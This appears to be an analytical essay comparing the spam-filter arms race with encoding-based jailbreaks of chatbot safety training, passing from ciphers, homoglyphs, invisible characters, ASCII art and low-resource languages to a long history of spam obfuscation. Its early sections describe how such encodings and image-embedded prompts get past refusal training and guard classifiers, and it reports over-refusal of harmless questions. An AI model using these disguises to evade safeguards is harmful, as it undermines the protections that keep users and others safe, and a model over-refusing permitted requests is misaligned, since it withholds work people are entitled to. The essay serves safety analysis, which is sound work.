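# What the spam filter arms race predicts about encoding-based jailbreaks of safety training

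## Filters, refusals and encodings

Developers train AI chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is any input that gets a chatbot to do what it was trained to refuse. In an encoding-based jailbreak, the user rewrites a request, for instance in a cipher or a rarely used language, so that the chatbot still understands it but no longer refuses. Email spammers used a similar trick when they misspelt and broke up words so that filters missed what recipients could still read. The contest between spammers and filters has run since the late 1990s, and much of it is on record, so it may be a guide to the contest over encoding-based jailbreaks, which dates from 2023.

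### What a spam filter does

Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* uses "spam" in a narrow sense, to mean unsolicited commercial email sent to a stranger. A spam filter is a program that separates spam from the mail a person wants. It can run on a mail server, at an organisation's gateway or on the recipient's own machine (Bhowmick and Hazarika, 2016, *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering*), and it examines the message's header (sender, route, subject line) and body. Many filters add up evidence into a score, giving large weights to words that are good indicators of spam, such as "free" and "congratulations". If the score passes a threshold, the filter rejects the message or moves it to a junk folder.

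A spam filter can block a legitimate message, which is a false positive, or let spam through, which is a false negative. The leak rate is the share of spam that gets through. Fawcett points out that the two errors are rarely equally serious, since a missed piece of spam is a slight irritation, while a lost legitimate message may matter a great deal. He cites the chief technology officer of a filtering company, who argued that blocking even a little real mail defeats the purpose of the filter, because users then have to search the junk folder for it.

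The threshold should depend on how bad each error is. Suppose the score is an accurate probability *p* that a message is spam, and the recipient minds losing a real message *c* times as much as seeing an unwanted one. The expected harm is then (1 − *p*) × *c* from blocking and *p* from delivering, so blocking is better only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). This threshold is one half if the errors are equally bad, and about 0.91 if losing a real message is ten times worse. One early filter in Fawcett's account used 0.999, which fits a recipient who would put up with 999 spam messages to save one real message.

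Requiring stronger evidence before blocking a message lets more spam through. Some real messages look like spam and some spam looks like real mail, so their scores overlap, and any threshold within the overlap misclassifies some messages. *A Suffix Tree Approach to Email Filtering* describes the threshold as a way for users to choose how much false-positive risk to accept, with an "inevitable rise in false negatives" as they reduce that risk. This tradeoff applies to a fixed filter and a fixed set of mail. A better filter separates the scores and can reduce both kinds of error, but a spammer who writes "f-r-e-e" makes them overlap more again, because a program searching for the word "free" no longer finds it.

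### How a chatbot comes to refuse

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that developers first pretrain to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act public summary of training content* reports more than ten trillion tokens of training text for one of its 2026 models, in many languages and including technical documentation and source code. A model learns many things from such text that nobody set out to teach it, including some ability to read ciphers and less common languages. However, the task of predicting text does not make the model decline requests.

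That comes from safety training, in which developers teach the pretrained model to turn harmful requests down. A common recipe, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out, mixes ordinary questions and answers with harmful prompts that each come with a refusal as the model answer. For a prompt *x* and a target answer made of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training adjusts the model to reduce

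−Σ log π(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁),

where π is the probability the model gives to each token of the target answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. In other words, the model learns to imitate the answers it is shown. The work cites earlier experiments by Bianchi and colleagues in which refusals made up only about 5% of the examples and yet were often enough to produce safe responses to about 95% of harmful prompts.

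The formula has no term for harm, so the model has to infer from the examples which features of a prompt call for a refusal, and a prompt's wording is easier to pick up on than its purpose. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the example of "Where can I shoot a good photo?", a harmless question that shares its verb with a threatening one. Models often refuse such questions, and this error, known as over-refusal, is the chatbot equivalent of a false positive. Kim and Kim split the refusals in the training data into a stock apology and an explanation of what was wrong with the request. The stock apologies encouraged the model to rely on superficial cues. Training on the explanations alone reduced over-refusal and kept safety at a comparable level, so at least part of the problem lies in how developers write the examples.

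Large developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a grading system rewards the better ones. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that OpenAI used to train its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. They show that this was brittle by comparing two prompts that asked for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. OpenAI's o3 answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one with slightly more suspicious phrasing. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to *r* = *h* × *s*, where *h* scores how helpful the answer is and *s* how well it keeps to the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. A clearly unsafe answer scores zero however helpful it is, while a refusal that offers safe alternatives can still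 score above zero. Since the reward now depends mainly on what the answer contains, the phrasing of the request should matter less, though a model can still misjudge what it has been asked.

All of this happens inside the model, but many companies also add a guard, a separate classifier that checks the model's inputs or outputs and can block them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with one classifier for inputs and another that checks the output as the model produces it. When a guard blocks an input, the model never receives the request and the user gets a fixed message instead of an answer. From the outside, this can look just like a refusal by the model, and Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) argue in *0%, 45%, or 99%* that published safety figures often credit a guard with refusals that the model produced. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, system-level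 classifiers and later detection of misuse as layers of one approach.

A guard is the closest thing in a chatbot to a spam filter. Both can block harmless messages or let harmful ones through, but a guard's operators may worry more about the second error, while a spam filter's worry more about the first. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the AI company Anthropic says it launched its Claude Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked, because it judged that a single dangerous success could be catastrophic. Blocked questions went to a less capable model. Anthropic later rewrote the guard's rules and retrained it, which cut the number of questions diverted this way by about 85% in its tests. For computer security, the company chose a wider safety margin in the next version, Fable 5.1, and accepted that the guard would still block some harmless work.

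Training can also reduce both kinds of error in a model's own refusals. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model handled unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refused fewer harmless ones.

### Families of encoding

An encoding here is any change to how a text is written that leaves its meaning recoverable. The simplest kind is a substitution cipher such as ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one thirteen places further along the alphabet and turns "good morning" into "tbbq zbeavat". Applying it again restores the original. Base64, a standard way of carrying computer data through text-only channels, rewrites every three bytes as four printable characters, so "good morning" becomes "Z29vZCBtb3JuaW5n", which is a third longer. Neither uses a secret key, so anyone who recognises the format can undo it exactly.

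Other disguises depend on the gap between how text looks and how computers store it. Unicode, the international standard for digital text, gives every character a number called a code point, and some characters with different code points look the same, such as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а". These look-alikes are called homoglyphs. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) observes that machines easily distinguish character sequences that people struggle to tell apart. A program therefore treats a word as different when a homoglyph replaces one of its letters, even though it looks the same to a reader. *Data interference* (2025) collects cases where homoglyphs distort the results of text analysis.

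Some characters are invisible, and inserting one in the middle of a word stops the word from matching an entry on a filter's list. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file and kept 130 as invisible, though other software might display some of them.

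The obvious remedy is normalisation, turning disguised text back into plain text before judging it, but deleting every invisible character would damage legitimate text. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a Persian word that means "a letter" with a zero-width non-joiner, an invisible character that stops two letters from connecting, and "names of" without it.

ASCII art uses characters as ink. The word "HI" can look like this:

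```
#   #  ###
#   #   #
#####   #
#   #   #
#   #  ###
```

It doesn't contain the letters H or I. Its meaning comes from how the symbols are arranged across several lines. A person sees the arrangement at a glance, but a language model receives it as one long row of symbols and line breaks.

The last family is low-resource languages, those with little text for a model to learn from. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025) names Chichewa, Inuktitut and Guarani as examples and puts most of the world's languages in this class. The label is loose. *ABAQUS* (Massoud and Ahmadi, 2026) found that research papers had applied it or a similar term to 1,073 languages, with between a few hundred and more than a billion speakers. It also scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on the data, models, tests and reference works available for each. Of these, 73.6% scored below 10, and more than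 half of those scored zero. If a model can barely read a language, it won't understand a disguised request either, while a language with plenty of training text probably has safety examples too. Attackers benefit from languages in between, where the model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training does not cover. Researchers call this mismatched generalisation.

A language is an encoding only in a loose sense, but the comparison is an old one. In a 1947 letter to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation wondered whether translation might be a problem in cryptography. Wiener replied that the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague for that. Weaver (1949), in *Translation*, still found it tempting to treat a Chinese book as an English one written in the "Chinese code". Hutchins (1999) calls the argument a fallacy that machine-translation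 researchers soon recognised, and says it comes from confusing decipherment with translation when the same person does both.

One of Weaver's anecdotes shows the difference between deciphering a message and translating it. A mathematician enciphered a message in Turkish and gave it to a colleague who knew no Turkish. The colleague recovered the letters almost perfectly but reported that he had failed, because they meant nothing to him.

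A short program can find a cipher's one correct solution, but translation involves choices. The usual morning greeting in Chichewa, "Mwadzuka bwanji", literally means "how have you woken", and whether to translate it as "good morning" depends on what the translator wants to keep. Chichewa also wasn't devised to hide anything. A guard that treats it as suspicious shuts out the people who speak it, whereas treating Base64 that way inconveniences some programmers. Languages still belong in the comparison because a request can keep its meaning in a form that safety training has hardly covered, but results for ciphers may not apply to them.

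### Who reads and who filters

A disguise works when the intended reader can decode it and the filter cannot. For spam, the reader is a person and the filter is a program that is much worse at reading. ROT13 would get an advertisement past a filter that looks for words, but the customer would not be able to read it either. Spammers therefore have to use disguises that people can still read, such as hyphens and look-alike letters.

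A jailbreak prompt has to be readable by the model rather than by a person, which changes the range of possible disguises. A capable model can read Base64 fairly easily, though it is gibberish to most people. Homoglyphs are harder for a model than for a person, who does not notice them, because the model receives unfamiliar characters and has to infer what they stand for.

A guard that screens requests before they reach the model works much like a spam filter. Zhang and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests, rewritten as either program code or formal logic, to each of two models behind a guard that handles only text. The guard blocked 28 to 30 of them. When the experimenters let the same guard check the plain request behind each disguise, which no guard in real use could do, it blocked 98, so most of its misses were due to the disguise. The model itself refused 34 to 44 of the disguised requests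 that got past the guard.

In another test, the researchers put 100 plainly worded harmful requests in pictures. Two text-only guards, which had blocked 100 and 81 of the requests as text, blocked none of the pictures, while a guard that also handles images blocked 99 in either format. The text-only guards did not block any harmless pictures either. Zhang and colleagues therefore subtract the share of harmless inputs blocked from the share of harmful inputs blocked. Measured against ordinary harmless requests, the difference for the two text-only guards was 87 and 80 percentage points in text and zero in pictures. The harm gap is the same subtraction applied to refusals, using matched harmful and harmless requests in the same format. It is a useful check on a low leak rate, because a model that refused everything in Base64 would leak nothing but have a harm gap of zero.

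Without the guard, the model both reads the request and decides whether to refuse it, and the comparison with spam is less certain. If the model gives a correct and useful answer to a Base64 request that it would have refused in plain English, poor reading can't explain the failure. Perhaps safety training tied refusal to the look of ordinary harmful requests, much as early filters tied weights to the spelling of "free". In that case, developers will have to deal with each new encoding separately. Refusal may instead depend on what the model takes a request to mean, and then it should hold up better as models get better at decoding, an advantage that no spam filter of the early 2000s had. The spam record therefore bears on whether refusal fails across encodings as early filters failed across spellings, and on whether the contest will settle in the same way.

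## 1998 to 2010: disguised spam and the filters that learned from it

The first spam filters were handwritten lists of words and phrases to block, so they depended on spelling. Some users wrote theirs with procmail, a Unix program that sorts incoming mail by rules. *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* (Brian Hayes, American Scientist, 2007) gives the example of a rule that rejects any message with "Free softwares!!" in its subject line. The rule doesn't catch the next advertisement, for "Cheap softwares!!", so somebody has to write another rule.

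Such rules worked well at first. In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) reports that a search for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam, along with 1.2% of his legitimate mail. He spent about six months adding rules, but the last few percent of spam was very hard to catch, and each time he made the rules stricter he lost more legitimate mail.

SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, made hand-written rules less brittle by giving each one a score and adding up the scores of the rules a message matched. The normal threshold for spam was 5. Its developers dealt with misspellings by listing them. Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, quote a rule that looks for "Vagira", "Vigara", "Viaggra" and "Viaegra". The rule misses any other misspelling until a developer adds it.

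### Graham's statistical filter

Graham gave up on rules and let a program work out which words mattered. Two groups of researchers had already tried this in 1998, one of them at Microsoft Research. The other, Patrick Pantel and Dekang Lin of the University of Manitoba, built a filter that caught 92% of spam but blocked 1.16% of legitimate mail, more than many people would have accepted. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham (2003) attributes their weaker results partly to a small training set of 160 spam messages and 466 others, and partly to their decision to ignore message headers.

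His own filter started from two collections, one of spam and one of legitimate mail, with about 4,000 messages in each. It split every message, header included, into tokens, which are mostly words, and counted how often each token occurred in each collection. Leaving aside some limits on extreme values, it then gave each token the score

*p* = (*s*/*S*) / (*s*/*S* + 2*g*/*G*),

where *s* is the number of times the token occurs in the *S* spam messages and *g* the number of times it occurs in the *G* legitimate ones. The score estimates the probability that a message containing the token is spam. Graham doubled *g* to make false positives less likely. He also held every score between 0.01 and 0.99, so that no single word could settle the matter, and gave a token that the filter had never met a score of 0.4, on the view that an unfamiliar word is probably innocent.

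When a new message arrives, the filter picks out the 15 tokens whose scores lie farthest from 0.5 and combines them. For two tokens with scores *a* and *b*, the combined score is

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

With more tokens, *ab* becomes the product of all the scores, and (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) becomes the product of all the (1 − score) terms. Graham blocked a message if the result was above 0.9. The formula is a simplified form of Bayes' theorem, so programmers call such filters Bayesian. It assumes that spam and legitimate mail are equally common and that words occur independently. The second assumption is false, but the filter worked well anyway.

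A year later Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, published some of the scores from his own filter. "Viagra" had a score of 0.9848 and "V1agra" 0.9998. Suppose that a message contains the drug's name and two innocent words, and that each innocent word scores 0.05 (a value made up for this example). With the plain spelling, the product of the scores is 0.9848 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.0025, and the product of the other terms is 0.0152 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.0137. The message therefore scores about 0.15. The same calculation gives these results for a misspelling:

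| Drug's name in the message | Score of the name | Score of the message |
|---|---|---|
| Plain spelling | 0.9848 | 0.15 |
| Misspelling new to the filter | 0.4 | 0.002 |
| The same misspelling once the filter has learned it | 0.9998 | 0.93 |

Misspelling "Viagra" as "V1agra" helps the spammer at first, because the filter has no evidence about the new word. Once the recipient has marked a few such messages as spam, the filter blocks messages with the misspelling that it would still have let through with the plain word. The misspelling is stronger evidence of spam because legitimate correspondents sometimes write "Viagra" but almost never "V1agra".

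The difference is this large partly because much of Graham's legitimate mail was about spam and mentioned the drug by name. He noted that the gap would be smaller for most people. The figure of 0.9998 is also partly a convention, since by January 2003 he was giving that score to any token that had appeared ten times or fewer in his spam and never in his other mail. If he kept that rule, his filter had learned "V1agra" from at most ten examples.

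### Why misspelling backfired

Graham reviewed the tricks spammers had tried by August 2003 and judged that every attempt to conceal suspicious words had failed. Breaking up a word, as in "S E X", left fragments that legitimate mail rarely contained, and in his filter a lone "S" in the subject line scored 0.9427. Spammers who put their text in a picture or a small program needed formatting code to display it, and that code was rare in ordinary mail. Misspellings worked only for a sender who was the first to use nearly all of those in the message, because the filter had already learned the ones used in earlier spam.

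Graham thought that an advertisement rewritten in neutral language had a better chance of getting past a filter than one with misspelled words, but that rewriting it would take a lot of work. Someone selling mortgages would have to avoid "refinance", "lenders" and "mortgage", and every euphemism that earlier mortgage spammers had used. Software could misspell words automatically, but Graham thought it would take AI to rewrite the advertisements. His filter caught over 99.7% of spam, and most of what it missed was a line or two of plain text with a link to a website that contained the sales pitch.

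These results come from Graham's own mailbox, and he was promoting the method. In the month to January 10, 2003, his filter missed 4 of about 1,750 spam messages and blocked three legitimate ones, including a message from Egypt written in capital letters. Overall, he counted five false positives in about 7,740 legitimate messages, but he did not trust the 0.06% rate because the sample was small. He was optimistic about filters that learn from each user's own mail. He was much less optimistic about a single filter for a whole network, since spammers could run a copy of it and adjust their messages until they passed.

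A spammer who never repeated a misspelling would leave the filter nothing to learn, and in principle there are enough spellings to do this. Rob Cockerham, who runs a humorous website, calculated that there are about 6 × 10²⁰ ways to spell "Viagra", by combining 62,424 sets of look-alike letters with every insertion of a stray character before, between and after them. Hayes, in American Scientist, objected that most of these are unreadable but estimated that at least a million are legible.

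Hayes then checked how many of these spellings spammers used. He read about 10,000 spam messages, found 113 spellings, and searched for each one in the 88,324 spam messages he had received over three years. If spammers had been generating a new spelling for each message, many spellings would have appeared only once. A few did, including three similar ones within a few days in June 2006, and nothing like those three turned up afterwards. But mostly the same spellings came back for months at a time, and "V1agra" alone appeared more than 400 times.

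The plain spellings "Viagra", "viagra" and "VIAGRA" were by far the most common. This puzzled Hayes, because a spammer who needed the disguise shouldn't have been sending thousands of undisguised messages, and one who didn't need it had no reason to use variants. Perhaps different senders had different habits, or enough recipients had no filter. His own filter sent nearly all of these messages to the junk folder, whatever the spelling. He could count only the 113 spellings he had noticed in his sample, so he may have missed some rare ones, but his count is good evidence that spammers used a tiny fraction of the possible spellings.

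Even a new spelling in every message would have helped spammers less than the number of possible spellings suggests. Graham's filter gives an unfamiliar token a score of 0.4, which is so close to neutral that the token would usually not be among the 15 used to score the message. The new spelling removes one incriminating word, but the header, the link and the rest of the sales pitch still count against the message.

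### Hiding among innocent words

A spammer can also leave the suspicious words in place and outweigh them with innocent ones. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how well this works. They used messages that Hotmail users had volunteered to label as spam or legitimate. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages from before May 2004 and tested them on 10,000 messages sent to different users in the first week of that month. One was a naive Bayes filter, a close relative of Graham's. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which sets the weights of all words together to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible.

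Lowd and Meek set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail. That figure overstates the error rate, because users had labelled some of those messages wrongly. Lowd and Meek then estimated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

Random dictionary words made matters worse for the spammer, because so much spam already contained them. Common English words helped, but it generally took about a thousand or more. The best method without access to the filter was to choose words that are frequent in ordinary English and rare in spam, working from public collections of each. A spammer who could send test messages and find out which ones the filter blocked needed far fewer words:

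| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes: words needed (test messages) | Maximum entropy: words needed (test messages) |
|---|---|---|
| By frequency, without access to the filter | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| By testing until enough good words turn up | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| By testing to find the best words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the other filter in normal use, but it was much easier to beat with feedback because it gave a few words very large weights. Lowd and Meek also briefly tested a lower false-positive rate of 5% and found that both filters became more vulnerable. A real service would want a rate well below 5%, so the table may understate how vulnerable the filters would be in practice.

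The researchers then added good words to the spam in a set of 5,000 messages and retrained the filters on the set, giving it extra weight. Before retraining, the attacks had cut the amount of spam blocked by 63% to 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. After retraining, both filters blocked within 1.4% of what they had blocked before any attack. Good words stop counting as good once spammers overuse them, just as misspellings come to count as signs of spam. But the experiment didn't test whether attackers could adapt to the retrained filters. The attacks drew on the same word lists before and after retraining, and Lowd and Meek said the defence depends on retraining the filter faster than spammers can find new words.

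Other experiments suggest that feedback made the difference. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) describes adding random words to a short spam message in 2004 and getting only 0.04% of the altered copies past his own filter. He then let the simulated spammer learn which copies had arrived by including a remote image that loads when the recipient opens the message. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get spam through. Mail programs can block this feedback by not loading remote images.

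He also reviewed a study by Wittel and Wu in which adding 50 common words to spam was enough to beat one filter, SpamBayes, but had no effect on another, CRM-114. Critics replied that the test messages had almost no header information, which most such filters rely on. Sellers of Bayesian filters said added words did little, while sellers of other kinds called them a serious threat.

Added words can also do damage when the filter catches the message. Once a user marks it as spam, the filter raises the scores of the innocent words in it, and may later block real mail that contains them. Graham-Cumming cites two tests by Stern, Mason and Shepherd in which this reduced the share of blocked messages that were spam from 84% to 67% and from 94% to 84%.

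Cutting off feedback is hard when the filter is public. In 2003, Graham already knew of a company that would run a customer's mailing through SpamAssassin and report whether the filter would stop it. Later spam operations sent test campaigns to their own accounts to check whether new templates got through.

### Twelve years of SpamAssassin rules

SpamAssassin's releases are public, so researchers can measure how well its hand-written rules work as spam changes. In 2010, Guerra and colleagues ran six releases, dating from 2002 to 2009, on the same 2,223,353 spam messages. The messages came from the Spam Archive, which Bruce Guenter had been collecting since 1998 through addresses that existed only to attract spam. This let the researchers test old rules on new spam and new rules on old spam.

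The developers replaced a large part of the rule set each time. The last column of the table shows what share of the rules in the previous listed release they removed.

| Release | Rules | Added | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2002 | 655 | | | |
| July 2003 | 591 | 283 | 347 | 53% |
| June 2004 | 463 | 187 | 315 | 53% |
| June 2005 | 500 | 159 | 122 | 26% |
| January 2007 | 636 | 367 | 231 | 46% |
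| June 2009 | 475 | 92 | 253 | 40% |

For each release, Guerra and colleagues counted how many of its newly written rules matched the average spam message in each year. The number peaked around the time the release came out and then fell, except for the 2009 release, which was too recent to judge. The rules from 2002 declined more slowly than the others. The researchers also identified which of the six releases had the most rules matching each message. By this measure, nearly every release did best on spam from the year before it appeared. The January 2007 release was the best for more than 65% of 2006 spam, but for less than 30% of 2007 spam.

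Guerra and colleagues conclude that spammers noticed when a release detected their methods and changed them within months. That is plausible, but the drop after 2006 may exaggerate the change. *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years*, by Wang, Irani and Pu, reports a spike in the same archive's volume in 2006. Guenter traced the spike to a single trap that accepted mail for any address at its domain and had collected huge numbers of duplicates. He disabled it after 2006, so some of the apparent change in spammers' methods between 2006 and 2007 could be a change in how the archive collected spam. The six releases are also ranked against each other, so a release can lose first place because a later one does better on the same messages.

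The fate of individual tricks was more varied. In a 2006 study, Calton Pu and Steve Webb described it with two terms borrowed from biology. A trick goes extinct if its share of spam falls to zero or nearly zero during the study, and it coexists with the filter if its share holds up until the end. *Spam Construction Trends*, by Irwin and Friedman, reports that 48% of the 495 SpamAssassin tests in that study showed extinction and 13% showed coexistence, while the rest fluctuated or showed mixed trends.

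Irwin and Friedman repeated Pu and Webb's analysis on 169,274 messages from South African mail servers and classified 51% of the tricks as extinct and 31% as coexisting. Pu and Webb had not published their exact criteria, so Irwin and Friedman had to devise their own. These count a trick as extinct even if it rarely appeared in the collection, which inflates the extinction figure. Both studies found that about half the tricks disappeared, but the share that survived depends heavily on the definition used.

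Guerra and colleagues added the date of SpamAssassin's first rule against each trick. Invalid dates in the header fell from 23% of spam before the rule to 4% after it, and subject lines in capital letters fell from 13% to 1%, but illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1% to 5%. Five of the ten persistent signs they list concern the greeting in which a sending computer gives its name to the receiving server. One of these, which suggests a home internet connection, rose from 1% to 7%.

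Spammers were moving to networks of hijacked home computers in these years, and that kind of greeting probably came with the machines. They could stop using capital letters without losing anything, but avoiding the greeting would have meant giving up cheap sending capacity. A sign of spam can also persist because matching one rule adds only part of the score needed to block a message.

The timing does not prove that the rules made the tricks disappear. Developers write rules against whatever is common at the time, and a trick that was about to fade anyway would show the same decline. One example Guerra and colleagues give to support their view is the use of web formatting code to break up words. But Pu and Webb had dated the start of its decline to the end of 2003, and SpamAssassin's rules against it first appeared in June 2004. Other filters may have caught it earlier.

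Many spammers also kept using old methods alongside new ones. When Guerra and colleagues grouped messages by which releases detected them, the largest group, with 41% of the messages, was spam that every release caught fairly well, from 57% of it under the 2002 rules to 98% under the 2007 rules. They suppose that this is classic spam that says "Viagra" undisguised, which would fit what Hayes found in his own mail. Another 36% almost entirely escaped the releases of 2002 to 2004, but the two most recent releases caught at least 99% of it. They also cite an earlier study of 2,500 messages, in which Sullivan concluded that spam changes slowly.

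A smaller group, 11% of the messages, got past every release most of the time. Most of this spam was from before 2002. Guerra and colleagues think an older version of the filter had probably detected this spam well, and that developers later dropped the rules for it because it had become rare. The group had begun to grow slightly again by 2010, and the researchers suggested combining old and new filters so that spammers could not return to abandoned tricks.

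All these detection rates come from part of a filter. The researchers switched off every test that needed outside information, such as lists of known spam senders, because they could not reconstruct those lists for earlier years. They kept the usual threshold of 5, which SpamAssassin's developers had chosen for a filter that included those tests, so the complete filter would have caught more. The study also can't show whether newer rules blocked more or fewer real messages, because the archive contains no legitimate mail.

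### Turning disguised words back into plain ones

Sharma and Lewis point out in *Exploiting spammers' tactics of obfuscations for better corporate level spam filtering* that a filter lags behind spammers because developers have to keep adding new misspellings to its vocabulary. Normalisation can avoid this delay. In January 2003, Graham sketched a simple version that would strip out spaces and punctuation and use a dictionary to pick out words. He did not make it a priority because his filter still had no trouble with disguised words.

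Lee and Ng (2005), in *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model*, built a full system. A hidden Markov model describes a process that passes through a series of unseen states and produces one visible symbol at most steps. Here the states are the letters of real words and the symbols are the characters in the message. The process usually produces the right letter, but it may produce a look-alike, add a stray character or skip a letter. Given the visible characters *o*, the program searches for the letters *x* that make

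P(*x*) × P(*o* | *x*)

as large as possible. The first factor is high for common English words and the second for likely alterations. For example, the model turns "mortg3ge" into "mortgage" rather than "mortgige" because only "mortgage" is in its dictionary of 45,475 words.

Lee and Ng trained the model on only 160 lines of disguised spam, which they had paired by hand with the original text. They also gave it measures of how similar two characters look and sound, so that it could infer that "<" may stand for "c" even if that substitution was not in the training lines. On 606 new lines, the model restored 796 of 849 disguised words, or 93.8%.

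The model's mistakes mostly came from unfamiliar words. It replaced anything outside its dictionary with words from the dictionary, so "Panasonic" became "pan sonic" and "Kournikova" became "our nikolai". Lee and Ng added a second component that could spell out unknown words letter by letter. With it, the model got about half of these words right, but its accuracy on disguised words fell to 92%. They argued that unknown words hardly matter for spam, since developers can add any word that spammers favour to the dictionary. They did not run a spam filter on the restored text, so the effect on leak rates and false positives remained unknown.

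The model was also slow. It processed 240 characters a second, so a message of 2,400 characters would take ten seconds. Two years later, Lee, Jeong and Choi's *Dynamically Weighted Hidden Markov Model for Spam Deobfuscation* reduced the model's size by merging states that behave alike, because the original had too many states to be practical.

Lee and Ng tried the simpler approach of detecting disguised text and blocking it without decoding it, and found detection surprisingly difficult. A classifier that used features such as the number of unknown words and of symbols inside words was right about 70% of the time, on a test where guessing would have scored 50%. A version of their hidden Markov model reached 84%. Ordinary mail can look a lot like disguised spam because it is full of typing errors, unusual web addresses and emoticons.

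This seems to contradict Graham, who found that disguises made spam easier to catch. But his filter only had to learn that particular strings, such as "V1agra", occurred in spam and not in his other mail, and it weighed them together with everything else in the message. Lee and Ng's classifiers had to recognise disguise in general, from a single line of text. A disguise is good evidence once a filter has examples of it, but weak evidence when the filter can detect only that the text looks odd.

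### Text in pictures

Since filters could recognize disguised text, some spammers put the whole advertisement into a picture, which most mail programs displayed when the recipient opened the message. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *The rise and rise of image-based spam*, dates the first examples to January 2003, but the method spread only later. He cites figures from the security company IronPort in which image spam rose from 1% of all spam in June 2005 to 16% a year later.

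Filter developers responded with optical character recognition, software that reads the text in an image. Fumera, Pillai and Roli (2006), in *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images*, tested it on spam from their own mailboxes. They trained a text classifier on ordinary messages and set it to block at most 1% of legitimate mail. The classifier missed 37% of the spam that came with pictures when it used only the typed text, and 19% when it used the text from the pictures instead. The researchers also transcribed the pictures by hand and got almost the same result, so errors by the recognition software were not yet a problem. None of the legitimate mail in their tests had pictures attached, so they could not measure how often the method would block legitimate mail with pictures.

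Extracting the text from every picture takes a lot of computing. Fumera and colleagues proposed doing it only when less demanding checks had not settled whether an email was spam, and storing each picture's text so that the filter could reuse it for identical copies. They had not yet seen distorted text in spam pictures, but they expected spammers to start using it.

By the time their paper came out in December 2006, spammers were already obscuring the text in pictures. Graham-Cumming describes pictures with random lines across the text and speckled backgrounds. The speckles also made every copy slightly different, so a filter could not recognise a picture it had blocked before. Other spammers cut a picture into pieces for the mail program to reassemble, or split the text between two frames of an animation so that neither frame was readable alone. The developers of SpamAssassin's text-recognition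 plug-in countered the split animations by merging the frames before reading them.

Some spammers also tried typefaces that were very hard for software to read, but these were almost as hard for people. The method soon disappeared, and Graham-Cumming presumed this was because the messages no longer worked as advertisements. Spammers already depended on a handful of replies per million messages, so they needed to keep most of their readers.

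Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2007), in *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images*, measured how much distorting the text in pictures helped spam evade detection. They took 1,779 real spam messages and replaced the pictures with artificial ones, using three kinds of distortion at ten strengths. A person could still read the text in all of them. The text-recognition plug-in caught every undistorted picture. At full strength, two of the distortions reduced its detection rate to zero, and the third reduced it to about 66%.

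The complete filter did much better. With its statistical classifier and internet checks switched on, SpamAssassin still caught between 75% and 90% of the messages whose pictures the plug-in could not read, because it recognized other signs of spam in them. The researchers then restored the original pictures and added 253 more messages. SpamAssassin caught over 80% of this real image spam without reading any pictures, and the plug-in raised the figure by only 6 percentage points. Biggio and colleagues did not report how much legitimate mail the same settings would have blocked. Even so, the experiment shows that a spammer could completely defeat the plug-in and still have most of the messages blocked.

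They recommended looking for signs of distortion instead of trying to read through it. Commercial filters were already doing something similar by late 2006. Graham-Cumming reported then that they checked a picture's colours, compression and use of animation. He warned that spammers might become so fond of disguising pictures that filters would catch the spam by the disguise alone, as had happened with text.

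Image spam peaked at the end of 2006, when it made up more than half of all spam by one estimate. The share varied widely between sources. In the Spam Archive, Wang and colleagues found that messages with pictures attached stayed below 5% throughout, so the long study of SpamAssassin's rules covers little of this episode. Image spam began to decline in mid-2007 and had almost disappeared by 2008. Better detection probably contributed, but pictures also use more bandwidth than text, so spammers who used them could send fewer messages in the same time. It is not clear which mattered more. Image spam returned briefly at the end of 2011 and reached about 8% of spam.

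## 2006 to 2026: what spam filtering costs and where it settled

Image spam was costly to send, and spammers have to cover their costs from sales. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) explains that the spam trade has run mainly on commission since at least 2005. An affiliate program runs the online shop, takes the payments and ships the pills, watches or software. Independent advertisers bring in the customers and earn a share of each sale, typically 40% for medicines, so getting a message past a filter earns them nothing unless somebody buys.

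### How many messages make a sale

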